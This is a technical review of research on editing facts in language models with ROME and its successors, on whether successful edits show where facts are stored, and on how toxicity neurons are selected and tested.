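ROME adds a new association to the matrix and may leave the old one in place. Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, split edited matrices into a sum of rank-one components ordered by size. In GPT-2 XL, the largest component pointed in almost the same direction as ROME's update (cosine similarity 0.98). Removing only that component restored the model's original answer for 87.1 per cent of 310 edits, and removing the eleven largest restored it for 94.5 per cent. Edits to newer models were harder to undo, with at most 80.0 per cent reversed in Llama 3 and 62.9 per cent in Qwen2.5.

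An edit also works in only one direction. Meng and colleagues note that "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" need separate edits. This is because ROME computes its key, k*, from the subject of the edited fact, which is "The Space Needle" in the first sentence. A prompt about Seattle produces the activations for "Seattle", which generally have little in common with k*, so the edited matrix returns nearly the same output as before.

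After a ROME edit, facts that follow from the edited one often stay unchanged. For example, a model edited to place the Space Needle in Paris should also place it in France. *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026) reports that GPT-2 XL after ROME edits answered 61.5 per cent of direct questions correctly, but only 12.5 per cent of questions that combined the new fact with another one. Stressing ROME's failures helps the paper's case for a rival method, but the 49-point gap is hard to dismiss, and the rival method still showed a gap of about 25 points.

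*Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) found a similar weakness in a version of Llama trained to reason step by step. After a single ROME edit, the model gave the new answer 36 per cent of the time and correctly answered 18 per cent of the questions that required it to use the new fact, for example in reverse or under another name. Edited reasoning models often returned to the old fact while reasoning, even when the edit had changed the next word they predicted.

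It isn't always clear which other facts should change after an edit. In *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2025), Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues give the example of replacing Michael Jordan with Reggie Miller as the most valuable basketball player of 1998. Should the model then infer that Miller played for the Chicago Bulls, or that the Bulls missed the finals?

Nishi and colleagues built an artificial world of 2,048 entities arranged in rings and trained a two-layer transformer on paths through it. Each entity had relations to its neighbours up to four steps away, so changing one relation determined exactly how the others had to change. The model's internal representations also formed rings. ROME changed the targeted relation, but it distorted these rings and sometimes destroyed them. The distortion was worse the farther the edit moved an entity. Nishi and colleagues report similar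 distortions in pretrained models' representations of the days of the week. The results suggest that failures on implied facts and damage to unrelated facts may have the same cause, though a small model trained on rings differs greatly from one trained on ordinary text.

An even simpler test is to add the word "not". In *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) edited models to make English the mother tongue of the French actress Danielle Darrieux. The models then also completed "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not" with "English". They gave the same answer when the edit had stated that her mother tongue was *not* English. The study tested nine successors of ROME, but not ROME itself, and all nine failed on negated questions across four datasets.

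ROME's design makes the same failure likely. The words "is not" come after the name, so they cannot affect the key at the last subject token, and the edited module adds the same vector with or without them. Only later layers could take the negation into account, and ROME chooses v* to make them produce the target word. Unedited language models can also mishandle negation, so editing may not be the only cause.

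The edits also reduce fluency. Fifteen volunteers compared texts from models edited with ROME and with constrained fine-tuning on 50 facts. They were 1.8 times as likely to judge ROME's text more consistent with the new fact, but 1.3 times as likely to judge it less fluent. The automatic measure of fluency, which detects repetition, had found almost no difference between the two methods.

### Collapse after a single edit

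For some facts, one ROME edit is enough to wreck a model, which may then repeat a single word endlessly. Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Rebuilding ROME*, found no reason for this in the derivation and traced it to the published code. The formula uses k*, the average over random texts, throughout. The code uses k* in one place and, in two others, the key of the plain prompt without any random text, here called k′:

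update = (v* − Wk′)(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk′)

In the original formula, the denominator (C⁻¹k*)ᵀk* is always positive. If the formula uses two different keys, the denominator can come arbitrarily close to zero, which makes the update very large.

In the two-neuron example, if the plain key is k′ = (1, −0.2) and everything else is as before, the denominator is 0.25 − 0.2 = 0.05, and the new matrix has the rows (11, 40) and (6, 25). This matrix still maps k′ to (3, 1), as intended, but it maps the frequent key (1, 0) to (11, 6) when it should return (1, 0).

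Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing*, independently found and measured the same mismatch. In GPT-2 XL, the denominator averaged 9.60 for ordinary facts and 0.04 for those that caused collapse. The worst of these edits raised the model's perplexity from 69 to 26,085. When k* was used everywhere, the highest perplexity was 71.

Yang and colleagues also identified which facts make a model collapse when edited. In GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, almost all of them have a single-token subject at the start of the prompt. The first token can attend only to itself, and its internal states are quite different from those of later tokens. Putting random text before the subject moves it out of first position, so the averaged key is far from the plain key. Llama 2 and Llama 3 mostly avoid the problem because their tokenisers put a special marker at the start of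 every text. Removing the marker made these models collapse too.

Using the same key throughout prevents the collapse, but the corrected version succeeded on only 5.2 per cent of the dangerous facts in GPT-2 XL. The other edits failed because the test prompts still began with the subject and so produced the unusual key. When Yang and colleagues added random text to the test prompts as well, efficacy rose to 100 per cent, though only 16.9 per cent of paraphrases gave the new answer.

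### Many edits in a row

Keeping a model up to date requires many edits to the same weights. Gupta and colleagues compared r-ROME, their corrected version of ROME, with the original on 5,000 CounterFact facts in GPT-J. They first applied each edit to a fresh copy of the model, then applied all the edits one after another to a single copy.

| Version | Efficacy | Paraphrase | Neighbourhood | Overall |
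|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, separate edits | 99.9 | 96.3 | 75.8 | 89.3 |
| r-ROME, separate edits | 99.7 | 99.1 | 80.6 | 92.2 |
| Original, in sequence | 62.4 | 59.1 | 52.1 | 57.5 |
| r-ROME, in sequence | 97.9 | 96.2 | 59.5 | 80.2 |

The original's scores in sequential editing look respectable even though the model has collapsed. Each measure only compares the probabilities of two words, so a broken model that ranks them more or less at random would score about 50 on each. Unedited GPT-J has an overall score of just 23.6 because it prefers the true facts. CounterFact scores alone are therefore a poor way to detect collapse.

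r-ROME avoided sudden collapse, but its neighbourhood score fell by 21 points compared with separate edits. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that performance on other tasks still declines as edits accumulate, and regard this as a limitation of ROME itself.

MEMIT, which Meng and colleagues introduced in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, extends ROME to many facts and several layers. *Learning to Edit Knowledge via Instruction-based Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2026) says MEMIT can add thousands of new associations, and *EvoEdit* (2025) describes it as coordinated low-rank updates with a closed-form solution for large batches. ROME constrains the matrix to return one new value exactly, whereas MEMIT fits new and old associations in the same least-squares problem, so it can accept a small error in one to reduce the error in another. MEMIT also spreads the change over several layers instead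 of making it all in a single matrix.

Recent tests agree that the original ROME cannot survive long sequences of edits. In *On Scope Classification and Current Knowledge-Editing Benchmarks* (2026), GPT-2 XL had lost all earlier edits and all the unrelated facts in the test after 25 edits, and GPT-J collapsed in the same way. Results for the later methods conflict:

- The same paper found no losses with MEMIT on GPT-J, and withdrew an earlier claim that all weight editing becomes unstable.
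- *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression* (2026) gives MEMIT between 0.34 and 0.96 out of 1 on GPT-J, but r-ROME never more than 0.1.
- *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026) reports scores below 0.1 for both.
- *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026) nevertheless chose r-ROME as its main method, citing its superior performance and its support for sequential edits.

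Stricter scoring explains some of this. Many tests of editing use teacher forcing, which supplies the correct earlier words of an answer while the model predicts the next one. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) found that every method scored lower when the model had to write the answer without this help. But scoring alone cannot explain the conflicting results for r-ROME on GPT-J. After 5,000 edits in a row, Gupta and colleagues still measured an average lead of 72 percentage points for the new object, which a model with near-zero accuracy would not show. Differences in settings or code are more likely to explain the conflict, and the published code has contained errors before.

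Ren and colleagues let the models write freely and used another language model to judge the answers. On their reasoning version of Llama, ROME's success rate fell from 36 per cent after one edit to 1 per cent after a long sequence. The model's average accuracy on reasoning tasks fell by only 2.7 points after 10 edits but was close to zero after 100. A simple alternative, which stores new facts as text and adds the relevant ones to the prompt, scored 85 per cent for single edits and 90 per cent in sequence. This method slows down each answer but leaves the weights unchanged.

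They also offer an explanation for the damage. A model's hidden states vary a great deal in some directions and hardly at all in others. A shift of 0.01 is negligible in a direction where states typically vary by 10, but it is 100 times the usual variation where they vary by 0.0001. Even a small edit can therefore cause a very large relative distortion in some directions, and repeated edits add to it. ROME's formula does not prevent this, because the matrix C weights inputs by how often they occur but nothing keeps the added vector Λ out of the output directions where states hardly vary.

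In long sequences of ROME edits, larger distortions went with lower scores (rank correlations between −0.86 and −0.91). This is weaker evidence than it seems, because anything that grows with the number of edits would correlate with the decline. Ren and colleagues call their account a falsifiable hypothesis. Limiting the distortion in those directions while making the same number of edits would better test whether it causes the collapse.

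## Whether a successful edit shows where a fact is stored

Meng and colleagues treated the success of ROME as confirmation of what causal tracing had suggested about GPT-2 XL. Their argument has three steps:

1. Causal tracing shows that the MLP outputs at a certain site are enough to restore the correct answer.
2. Changing the weights at that site makes the model give a new answer.
3. Therefore the weights at that site store the fact.

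A successful edit shows where a fact is stored only if the edit would have failed, or at least worked less well, at a site that did not store the fact. If edits work everywhere, success at one site is no evidence that the fact is stored there. Researchers have tested this by comparing causal tracing results with edit success for individual facts, and by editing at randomly chosen sites.

### Comparing traces and edits fact by fact

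In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Hase, Bansal and colleagues ran the comparison on GPT-J, which has 28 layers and 6 billion parameters. They took about a tenth of CounterFact and kept the 652 facts that the model completed correctly. For each fact, they traced the MLP modules five layers at a time and used ROME to edit it at nine different layers between 1 and 28.

The tracing results alone gave some reason for doubt. ROME and MEMIT edit facts in GPT-J very reliably, normally somewhere in layers 4 to 9, but many of the facts had their strongest tracing effects in other layers, such as 1 to 3 or 16 to 20. The exact peaks depend on the window size, because windows at either end of the network contain fewer layers.

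To compare the two experiments, Hase and colleagues put both on a scale with a maximum of 1. The tracing effect of a layer is its share of the total effect, using whichever token gives the largest share. The success of an edit is its rewrite score:

rewrite score = (P_after − P_before) / (1 − P_before)

where P is the probability of the new, false answer. An edit that raises this probability from 2 to 51 per cent scores 0.49/0.98 = 0.5.

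Facts with a stronger tracing effect at layer 6 were very slightly harder to edit at that layer, with a correlation of −0.13 between tracing effect and edit success. At most other layers, the correlation was close to zero. If edits worked best where the model stores a fact, the correlation should have been positive.

Hase and colleagues also fitted regressions to the scores of all the edits. The layer ROME had edited accounted on its own for 94.7% of the variation in the scores (R² = 0.947), and the tracing effect on its own accounted for 1.6%. Together they accounted for 94.8%, so once you know the layer, knowing the tracing effect barely helps you predict whether the edit will work.

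The result held for GPT-2 XL, for the zsRE questions, for ten-layer windows and for tracing effects measured only at the last subject token. It also held in a test of necessity that set clean MLP outputs to zero.

One possible explanation is that the model spreads each fact over so many layers that any edit changes part of it. Hase and colleagues therefore separately examined 74 facts with concentrated traces, in which at most three other layers reached half the effect of the strongest one. For these facts, adding the tracing effect raised R² only from 0.927 to 0.929.

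### Editing problems that resemble tracing

An ordinary edit inserts a false answer about an intact subject, while a causal trace corrupts the subject and measures the recovery of the true answer. Hase and colleagues designed four other editing problems to find out whether these differences explain the missing correlation. In their example, the ordinary edit changes the model's answer for the location of the Autonomous University of Madrid from Spain to Sweden.

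They tried each problem with ROME, MEMIT and constrained fine-tuning of one layer or five. The last column shows the largest increase in R², across these methods, from adding tracing results to a regression that already included the choice of layer.

| Editing problem | Subject in the prompt | Aim of the edit | Largest gain in R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary edit | Intact | Make "Sweden" more likely | 0.002 |
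| Tracing Reversal | Intact | Make the answer from the corrupted run more likely | 0.015 |
| Fact Erasure | Intact | Make "Spain" less likely | 0.003 |
| Fact Amplification | Intact | Make "Spain" more likely | 0.011 |
| Fact Forcing | Corrupted with noise | Make "Spain" more likely | 0.032 |

Fact Forcing is the closest to tracing, apparently because it adds noise to the subject. Fact Amplification has the same aim but leaves the subject intact, and its gain is only a third as large. In Fact Forcing, the edited layer has to supply information that the noise has removed, as a restored layer does in a trace.

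Even so, with fine-tuning, the choice of layer alone explains 63 per cent of the variation in edit success, and tracing adds only about 3 percentage points. With ROME, it adds 0.3 points. This is probably because tracing restores a layer's normal output, while an edit can make the layer produce almost any output, so a layer that normally contributes nothing to a fact can still be a good place to add a vector that produces the right answer.

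### The objection that edits nearly always succeed

An obvious statistical objection to these results is that almost all the facts in the layer 6 correlation had rewrite scores close to the maximum, so no variable could explain much of the difference between them. ROME's average score was 99 per cent at layer 6 and above 96 per cent at every other layer tested except the last.

The R² of 0.947 is also less impressive than it looks. The paper's error figures imply that the average score at layer 28 was close to zero, so most of the variation is the difference between layer 28 and the other layers. Any regression that includes layer as a predictor will capture this difference, which leaves about 5 per cent of the variation for tracing to explain.

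Results with the other scores and methods rebut much of this objection. When Hase and colleagues measured ROME's success on paraphrases, the layer explained only 27.9 per cent of the variation, and tracing explained just 2.4 points more. For constrained fine-tuning of one layer, the figures were 6.1 per cent and 0.2 points. Tracing never added more than 3.2 points for any combination of score, method and editing problem in the paper.

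The regression fits a separate slope for each layer, and a slope can be negative, so even these small gains do not show that edits work better where tracing effects are stronger. For the average of the three editing scores, the relationship with tracing was somewhat negative at most layers.

The objection is partly right. A paraphrase score based on a couple of prompts is noisy, and noise could hide a modest relationship. But the high success rate weakens the original argument more than it weakens the critics' case, because if ROME can change nearly any fact at nearly any layer from 1 to 25, success at one layer cannot show that the fact is stored there.

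### Why the averages agreed

Meng and colleagues had also compared tracing with editing across layers, and found that both peaked at almost the same layer of GPT-2 XL. But they averaged each result over many facts, and the averages can peak at the same layer even if tracing and editing peak at different layers for individual facts.

Suppose the tracing effects of one fact peak at layer 4 and those of another at layer 8, and both peaks are broad. Their average then peaks at about layer 6. If ROME works best at layer 6 for every fact, average tracing effect and average editing success peak at the same layer, although neither fact has its strongest tracing effect there. Hase and colleagues found roughly this pattern. The choice of layer matters a good deal for editing, but the same layers tend to work best whatever the individual fact's trace looks like.

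The best layer also depends on what counts as a good edit. Hase and colleagues measured essence drift by having the unedited model write five short texts that began with the subject's name and "is a", then checking how much the edit raised the model's perplexity on them. Editing later layers generally caused less drift, whereas editing earlier layers mostly gave better results on the other scores. Including essence drift in the overall score flattened its curve across layers and moved the best region towards the middle of the network.

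They still credit causal tracing with drawing attention to the last subject token, where ROME works better on average, but they note that a comparison for each fact would be stronger evidence.

### Edits at random attention heads

A more direct test of the missing premise is to edit parts of a model that nobody has reason to think are responsible. Wang and Veitch did this for truthfulness instead of single facts in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025). They used Alpaca-7B, which has 32 layers with 32 attention heads each, and TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that people often answer wrongly because of common misconceptions.

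They started from an existing method called inference-time intervention. It trains a probe on each head's output to separate true answers from false ones, then selects the 16 heads with the most accurate probes. While the model generates text, the method adds a fixed vector to each selected head's output. The vector points from the average activation for false answers to the average for true ones.

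The selected heads seemed special at first. Wang and Veitch compared them with 16 random sets of 16 heads. They scored the model's answers for both truthfulness and informativeness, since a model can avoid falsehoods by saying nothing useful. Intervening on the selected heads led to much higher scores (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸), and the vectors often had no noticeable effect at the random heads.

But the method uses the same activations to choose the heads and to calculate the vectors. If a head's activations are similar for true and false answers, its probe will be inaccurate and its vector will be mostly noise. The vector may then fail even if a better one would have worked at that head.

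Wang and Veitch therefore searched for the best possible edit at each set of heads. They trained the edits on pairs of true and false answers, with an objective that makes the true answer more likely relative to the false one by a set margin. At each layer, the edit adds the vector

(a · o) W b

to the residual stream. Here o contains the outputs of all the heads in the layer, W is the matrix that writes them to the residual stream, and a and b are learned. To confine an edit to certain heads, they set b to zero for all the others.

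Optimised edits to the 16 selected heads steered the model about as well as the same kind of training applied to every head. But 16 random heads often did just as well, so this success is weak evidence that truthfulness is located in the selected heads. Wang and Veitch then edited 24 random heads one at a time, and five of them matched the result for the whole model. None of the five had an accurate probe. If that proportion held throughout the model, editing any one of roughly 200 of its 1,024 heads would match the whole-model result.

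The edits are slightly less local than the number of heads suggests. Only b is confined to the chosen heads, while the strength of the edit, a · o, can depend on every head in the layer. A "single-head" edit therefore writes through one head but may read from 32, which weakens the claim that one head is enough. This does not restore the case for the selected heads, because the optimised edits at those heads could also depend on the whole layer.

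The selected heads kept a slight advantage on multiple-choice questions, which compare the probabilities of fixed answers. Wang and Veitch suggest that these heads might have a special role in what the model "knows" but not in what it writes, though they don't consider the result rigorous evidence for this either.

### Edits that open a dormant pathway

How can an edit work in a module that plays no part in the behaviour? *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* gives an answer based on patching a single direction in a module's activations. If x_A and x_B are the activations for two prompts and v is a vector of length 1, patching from A into B gives

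x_B + (v · x_A − v · x_B) v

An MLP module might have two neurons and an output matrix that passes on only the second neuron's activation. If the activations were (4, 0) for a prompt about the Eiffel Tower and (0, 0) for one about the Colosseum, the module's output would be 0 in both cases, so it could not help the model distinguish the two prompts.

Suppose we now patch from the Eiffel Tower prompt into the Colosseum prompt along v = (1, 1)/√2. The patched activations are (2, 2) and the output is 2. The patch has used a difference in the first neuron, which is disconnected from the output, to switch on the second, which is normally dormant. Copying both activations would give (4, 0) and leave the output at 0. If later layers respond to an output of 2 by predicting "Paris", we could wrongly conclude that the patch found where the model represents the tower's location.

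Real MLP modules allow many such combinations. The output matrix in GPT-2 XL turns 6,400 activations into 1,600 numbers, so at least 4,800 independent directions in the activations have no effect on its output.

The paper found the same effect with real facts in GPT-2 XL. Gradient descent found directions that, when patched, changed the model's answer from "Paris" to "Rome". This change disappeared after the researchers removed the part of the direction that the output matrix ignores, and patching all of the module's activations did almost nothing. In the John and Mary task, they found a working direction even after replacing an MLP module's weights with random numbers, so that patch could not have depended on anything the module had learned.

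#### The link to rank-one edits

A ROME edit adds (b · x)a to the module's output, where x is the vector of activations, a is the vector Λ from the update rule, and b is C⁻¹k*.

An intervention on a single direction can have nearly the same effect as ROME's edit. Replacing x with x − (v · x)v, where v can now have any length, changes the output by −(v · x)Wv. To imitate ROME, v needs a part that W maps to a multiple of a. It can also have a second part, u, that W maps to zero, so the researchers could choose u freely to make −(v · x) behave like ROME's b · x.

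In layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL, this intervention closely reproduced the ROME edits. Without u, every rewrite score fell below 0.001. A ROME edit in these layers therefore seems to work by using activations that the original matrix discarded to detect the subject, and connecting those activations to a new output. The activations must identify the subject for this to work, but the module's weights need not have stored the fact.

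The close match begins at layer 20, just above layer 18, where ROME's edits generalised best. The comparison covered only the rewrite score and the overall size of the change to the model, and did not test related facts. It shows that rank-one edits can succeed without a stored fact, but does not settle whether the middle MLP modules also store facts. It is fine for an editing method to open a dormant pathway, since an edit is supposed to change the model, but the edit's success does not show that the fact was already there.

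### What an edit may be doing instead

Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit overrides the stored fact. A model accumulates information about a subject over many layers, and a strong enough vector from one layer may outweigh the contributions of five or ten other layers before or after it. On this view, many layers could store a given fact, but only some of them do.

They admit that this would be surprising, because arbitrarily rearranging a transformer's layers does great damage. The BERT experiment behind Meng and colleagues' similar conjecture swapped only adjacent layers, so a layer may be interchangeable with its neighbours but not with distant layers. ROME also has an advantage over a moved layer, because it optimises its new vector for the layer where it will be added.

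Hochman and colleagues offer a different explanation. They found that a model has to process a name in several layers before it can recall a fact. They suggest that an edit can succeed at any necessary stage of this process, whether or not the fact is stored there, but they did not test this by editing.

The two explanations make different predictions about late layers. In Llama and Qwen, the model could usually answer without processing the name beyond about layer 5 or 8. If the same is true of GPT-J, ROME's success at layer 25 cannot come from changing a necessary step. The name's state at that depth may still affect later tokens, however, so an edit there could replace the answer before it reaches the output, which fits the overriding explanation better. Each explanation may be right for different layers, but neither requires the edited layer to store the fact.

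### When localisation helped

*Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed and colleagues, 2024) argues that earlier studies looked for facts in the wrong places. It distinguishes the components that look up a fact from those that extract the answer and pass it to the output. Methods such as causal tracing measure effects on the output, so they may favour the components that extract the answer. Editing those components could stop the model from giving the answer in one format but leave the fact available in others.

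They tested this on Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B, partly with a set of 1,567 athletes who each play basketball, baseball or football. They trained probes to read an athlete's sport from the hidden states. The probes' accuracy rose steeply from layer 2 to layer 7 or 8, so they took the MLP modules in these layers to be where the model looks up the sport.

CounterFact's answers are too varied for such probes, so they first found the components that directly affect the answer's score. They then selected the MLP modules that most affect the score through those components.

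In one experiment, Guo and colleagues fine-tuned selected parts of a model so that it would no longer name the sport of any basketball player. The training also penalised errors about other athletes and on ordinary text. The table shows how often the model still gave the correct answer afterwards, so lower figures are better. The training did not include the multiple-choice questions.

| Parts of the model trained | Original prompt | Multiple choice |
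|---|---|---|
| Fact-lookup MLP modules | 0.2% | 11.0% |
| Components found by causal tracing | 20.1% | 84.9% |
| Components found by attribution patching | 0.0% | 76.7% |
| Random components | 95.2% | 82.2% |
| All MLP modules | 0.0% | 27.9% |
| Whole model | 0.0% | 19.6% |

Training the components found by attribution patching removed the answer completely in the original format, but the model could still choose it from a list about three-quarters of the time. Training the fact-lookup modules worked in both formats. In a separate experiment that gave individual athletes a new sport, training these modules also made the new answers carry over to multiple-choice questions much better than any other choice of components did.

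The table is stronger evidence against output-based methods than for the lookup site. Training the whole model came within 9 points of the best result, and guessing among four sports would give 25 per cent. The random control is also weak, because training the random components failed even on the original prompt. Guo and colleagues used the learning rate they had tuned for causal tracing, and a better rate might have made the comparison fairer.

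They next retrained the edited models on the true sports of half the athletes and tested them on the other half. The retraining recovered up to 63 per cent of the removed facts after edits at the sites found by causal tracing, but only about 20 per cent after edits to the lookup modules. The appendix again describes training the whole model, all MLP modules or random components as competitive with training the lookup modules.

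Probes gave the most direct evidence that an edit can leave a stored fact in place. After edits at the sites found by causal tracing, the model gave a different answer, but probes could still read the original sport from early layers with almost 100 per cent accuracy. Some of this accuracy was inevitable, because an edit in a late layer cannot change the states in earlier layers, and causal tracing had mostly selected later MLP modules in Gemma-7B. But the result is also what one would expect if the edit overrides the fact after the model has looked it up.

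These results conflict less with those of Hase and colleagues than they seem to. In the editing experiments, edits at all the chosen sites worked about equally well on the original prompts, so success on those prompts again gave no information about where a fact is stored. Differences appeared only when Guo and colleagues changed the format of the question or retrained the model.

### Controls that would make an edit count as evidence

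The most important control is to make the same kind of edit at random locations of the same size, optimising the edit and its learning rate separately for each location. Wang and Veitch's selected heads easily outperformed random ones until the edit was optimised for the random heads too, and the random components in the unlearning experiment may have been at a similar disadvantage.

A localisation method should also predict which layer is best to edit for each fact. If it places one fact in layer 4 and another in layer 18, editing each fact at its own layer should work better than swapping the layers or using one good layer for both. Hase and colleagues made this kind of comparison and found that choosing layers by causal tracing gave no such advantage.

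When an edit or patch acts along one direction, researchers can remove the part of that direction that the rest of the model ignores and check whether the effect remains. In the John and Mary task, patching a direction in an MLP module lowered the logit difference by 46.7 per cent before this removal but only 13.5 per cent after it. Patching a direction in the residual stream lowered it by 140.7 per cent before and 127.5 per cent after. As another control, researchers can replace the module's weights with random ones before the edit. If ROME could still make the model place the Space Needle in Paris, its success would not depend on anything the original weights had stored.

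Experiments that only remove information are better evidence of storage than experiments that insert a new answer, because an edit almost anywhere in the model can override the old answer. Guo and colleagues came close to a removal-only experiment when they set selected weights to zero without training new values. For edits of equal size, the effect of removing weights carried over better to multiple-choice questions when the weights came from the lookup modules than when they came from elsewhere. A strong removal test would show that the fact has disappeared from paraphrases, other formats and the hidden states, that it does not return after a little retraining, and that removing as many weights elsewhere does not have the same effect. Backup routes complicate the test, since the model may still recall a fact after losing a part that stored it.

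How many of these controls a study needs depends on what it claims. Wang and Veitch point out that someone who wants to monitor truthfulness by watching a few heads needs to know that those heads are at least necessary for it. Otherwise, a change elsewhere could make the model less truthful without affecting those heads.

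## How toxicity neurons are found and tested

Causal tracing needs a correct answer to restore, and toxic text has none, so most research on toxicity starts from neurons instead. Researchers select neurons that seem linked to toxic language, change them or the vectors they write, and score the text the model then produces.

### Selecting neurons by what they write

Lee and colleagues selected neurons in GPT-2 Medium by their weights. They first trained a toxicity probe, a vector W, on 561,808 online comments labelled toxic or non-toxic and released by Jigsaw, the team behind the Perspective API. For each comment, they averaged the model's last-layer hidden states over all tokens to get x̄, and they trained W so that the dot product W · x̄ separates toxic comments from the rest. The probe classified 94 per cent of held-out comments correctly. This figure is hard to judge without the share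 of toxic comments, because if one in ten were toxic, a classifier that labelled every comment non-toxic would score 90 per cent.

W and the model's value vectors each have 1,024 numbers, so they can be compared directly. Lee and colleagues ranked all 98,304 value vectors by their cosine similarity with W, which is 1 if two vectors point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. They kept the top 128, about 0.13 per cent of the model's neurons, and found similar results with other cut-offs.

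Multiplying these vectors by the vocabulary matrix shows which words they promote. Neuron 770 in layer 19 promotes swear words, along with "garbage" and "trash". A neuron in layer 12 promotes "delusional", "hypocritical" and "arrogant", and one in layer 16 promotes "disgrace", "shameful" and "coward".

To find what the 128 vectors have in common, Lee and colleagues stacked them into a matrix A and applied singular value decomposition. The first singular vector is the unit vector u that maximises ‖Au‖², the sum of the squared dot products of u with the 128 vectors. The second maximises the same sum among unit vectors perpendicular to the first, and so on. For the two vectors (3, 1) and (3, −1), the first singular vector is (1, 0), with a sum of 18, or 90 per cent of the total, and the second is (0, 1), with a sum of 2. In GPT-2 Medium, the first singular vector promotes insults and swear words,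 while the second and third promote mostly sexual words.

This selection always returns 128 neurons, even if the model has fewer that promote toxic text. The search for knowledge neurons has the same weakness. In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) trained similar probes on four models and took the 256 value vectors closest to each probe. As a stricter test, they had GPT-4o judge whether any of the ten tokens a value vector promotes most was toxic. Only 59 neurons passed in GPT-2 Medium, 14 in Mistral-7B, seven in Llama-3.1-8B and three in Gemma-2-2B. Most of the neurons closest to a probe therefore do not obviously promote toxic words, especially in the newer models.

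### Selecting neurons by when they are active

Neurons can also be selected by their activations. *Whispering Experts* (Suau, Delobelle and colleagues, 2024) introduces AurA, short for AUROC adaptation, which treats each neuron as a toxicity classifier and weakens it according to how well it detects toxic text.

The researchers ran each model on 500 toxic and 2,000 non-toxic sentences from Jigsaw's data. For every neuron, they recorded the highest value in each sentence before the non-linear function. Unlike Lee and colleagues, they also count the outputs of an MLP module's second matrix as neurons, which gives GPT-2 XL 8,000 neurons per layer instead of 6,400.

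The AUROC, or area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well these responses separate the two groups. It is the probability that a random toxic sentence produces a higher response than a random non-toxic one. A neuron with no connection to toxicity scores about 0.5, and a perfect classifier scores 1. AurA multiplies the response of every neuron above 0.5 by

α = 1 − 2(AUROC − 0.5)

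and leaves the other neurons alone.

Suppose a neuron's highest responses are 3 and 1 for two toxic sentences, and 2 and 0 for two non-toxic ones. The neuron responds more strongly to the toxic sentence in three of the four possible pairs, so its AUROC is 0.75 and α is 0.5. AurA then halves the neuron's response to both toxic and non-toxic text. A neuron with an AUROC of 0.9 would keep a fifth of its response. The strongest neurons that Suau and colleagues found have an α of roughly 0.2 to 0.3, so each responds more strongly to the toxic sentence in 85 to 90 per cent of pairs.

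Since α does not depend on the text, AurA can be built into the weights by multiplying the neuron's row of the matrix and its bias term by α. The edited model needs no extra computation.

About half of all irrelevant neurons would have an AUROC above 0.5 by chance. With this many sentences, though, chance would typically move a neuron's AUROC by only about 0.014, and AurA would then reduce its response by 3 per cent. When Suau and colleagues instead set every neuron above 0.5 to zero in MPT-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, its perplexity rose from 5.98 to more than 1,000. These neurons therefore do much more than produce toxic text, and AurA's success is not evidence that toxicity is confined to a few of them.

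Selecting neurons by activation and by value vector can pick out different neurons. A neuron might detect an insult and promote an apology, in which case AurA would weaken a neuron that makes the model less toxic. Another might have a value vector that promotes swear words but almost never be active. The weights show what a neuron could contribute and the AUROC shows when it responds, but neither measures how much it contributes to the toxic text the model writes.

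### The prompts and the classifiers

Most of these experiments use the dataset that Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) introduced in *RealToxicityPrompts*. They drew 25,000 sentences from English web text in each of four ranges of toxicity and used the first half of each sentence as a prompt. They then had five language models, including GPT-2 and GPT-3, write 25 continuations of each prompt.

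For 1,225 of the prompts, every model wrote at least one continuation with a toxicity score of 0.9. These prompts make up the challenge set, which has 1,199 prompts in the version that Lee and colleagues and Yang and colleagues used. Many are toxic themselves, while others look harmless but end with an opening quotation mark or words like "full of". Results on this set therefore describe how a model responds to prompts that are unusually likely to elicit toxic text. Given 25 attempts at each non-toxic prompt from the full collection, GPT-2 still wrote at least one toxic text for 48 per cent of them.

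Perspective defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable, and likely to make people leave a discussion. Its score is an estimated probability that a text is toxic, so a text that scores 0.9 is not necessarily more offensive than one that scores 0.6. Gehman and colleagues agreed with 80 per cent of its labels for 100 texts written by GPT-2, and with 88 per cent for 100 web documents. The tool is therefore somewhat less reliable on text written by language models, which is what these experiments score.

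Perspective can also change without notice, which makes old results hard to reproduce. Suau and colleagues therefore replaced it with a public classifier based on RoBERTa, a variant of BERT. They chose it from seven public classifiers because it agreed best with Perspective (κ = 0.66, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). It still labelled only 41.2 per cent of the texts toxic, compared with 55.7 per cent for Perspective. The other six labelled between 6.0 and 87.8 per cent toxic.

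Toxicity scores from different papers are not comparable. On the challenge set, Lee and colleagues measured a score of 0.453 for unmodified GPT-2 Medium using Perspective, while Yang and colleagues measured 0.545 using a classifier called Detoxify. Some papers also report an average score, while others report the share of texts or prompts above a threshold.

### Subtracting a vector from the last layer

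To test their toxic vectors, Lee and colleagues subtracted one of them from the last layer's residual stream while GPT-2 Medium was writing:

x ← x − αv

Here α is a fixed strength, unrelated to the α in AurA. They chose it so that perplexity rose about as much as it did in a copy of the model trained against toxicity with DPO, a fine-tuning method that uses pairs of preferred and rejected texts.

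| Vector subtracted | Toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.453 | 21.7 |
| Value vector of neuron 770, layer 19 | 0.305 | 23.30 |
| First singular vector | 0.268 | 23.48 |
| Probe direction | 0.245 | 23.56 |

Subtracting a single value vector lowered the toxicity score by a third, and subtracting the probe direction lowered it by 46 per cent. The overlap between the model's continuations and real Wikipedia text, a second measure of quality, hardly changed.

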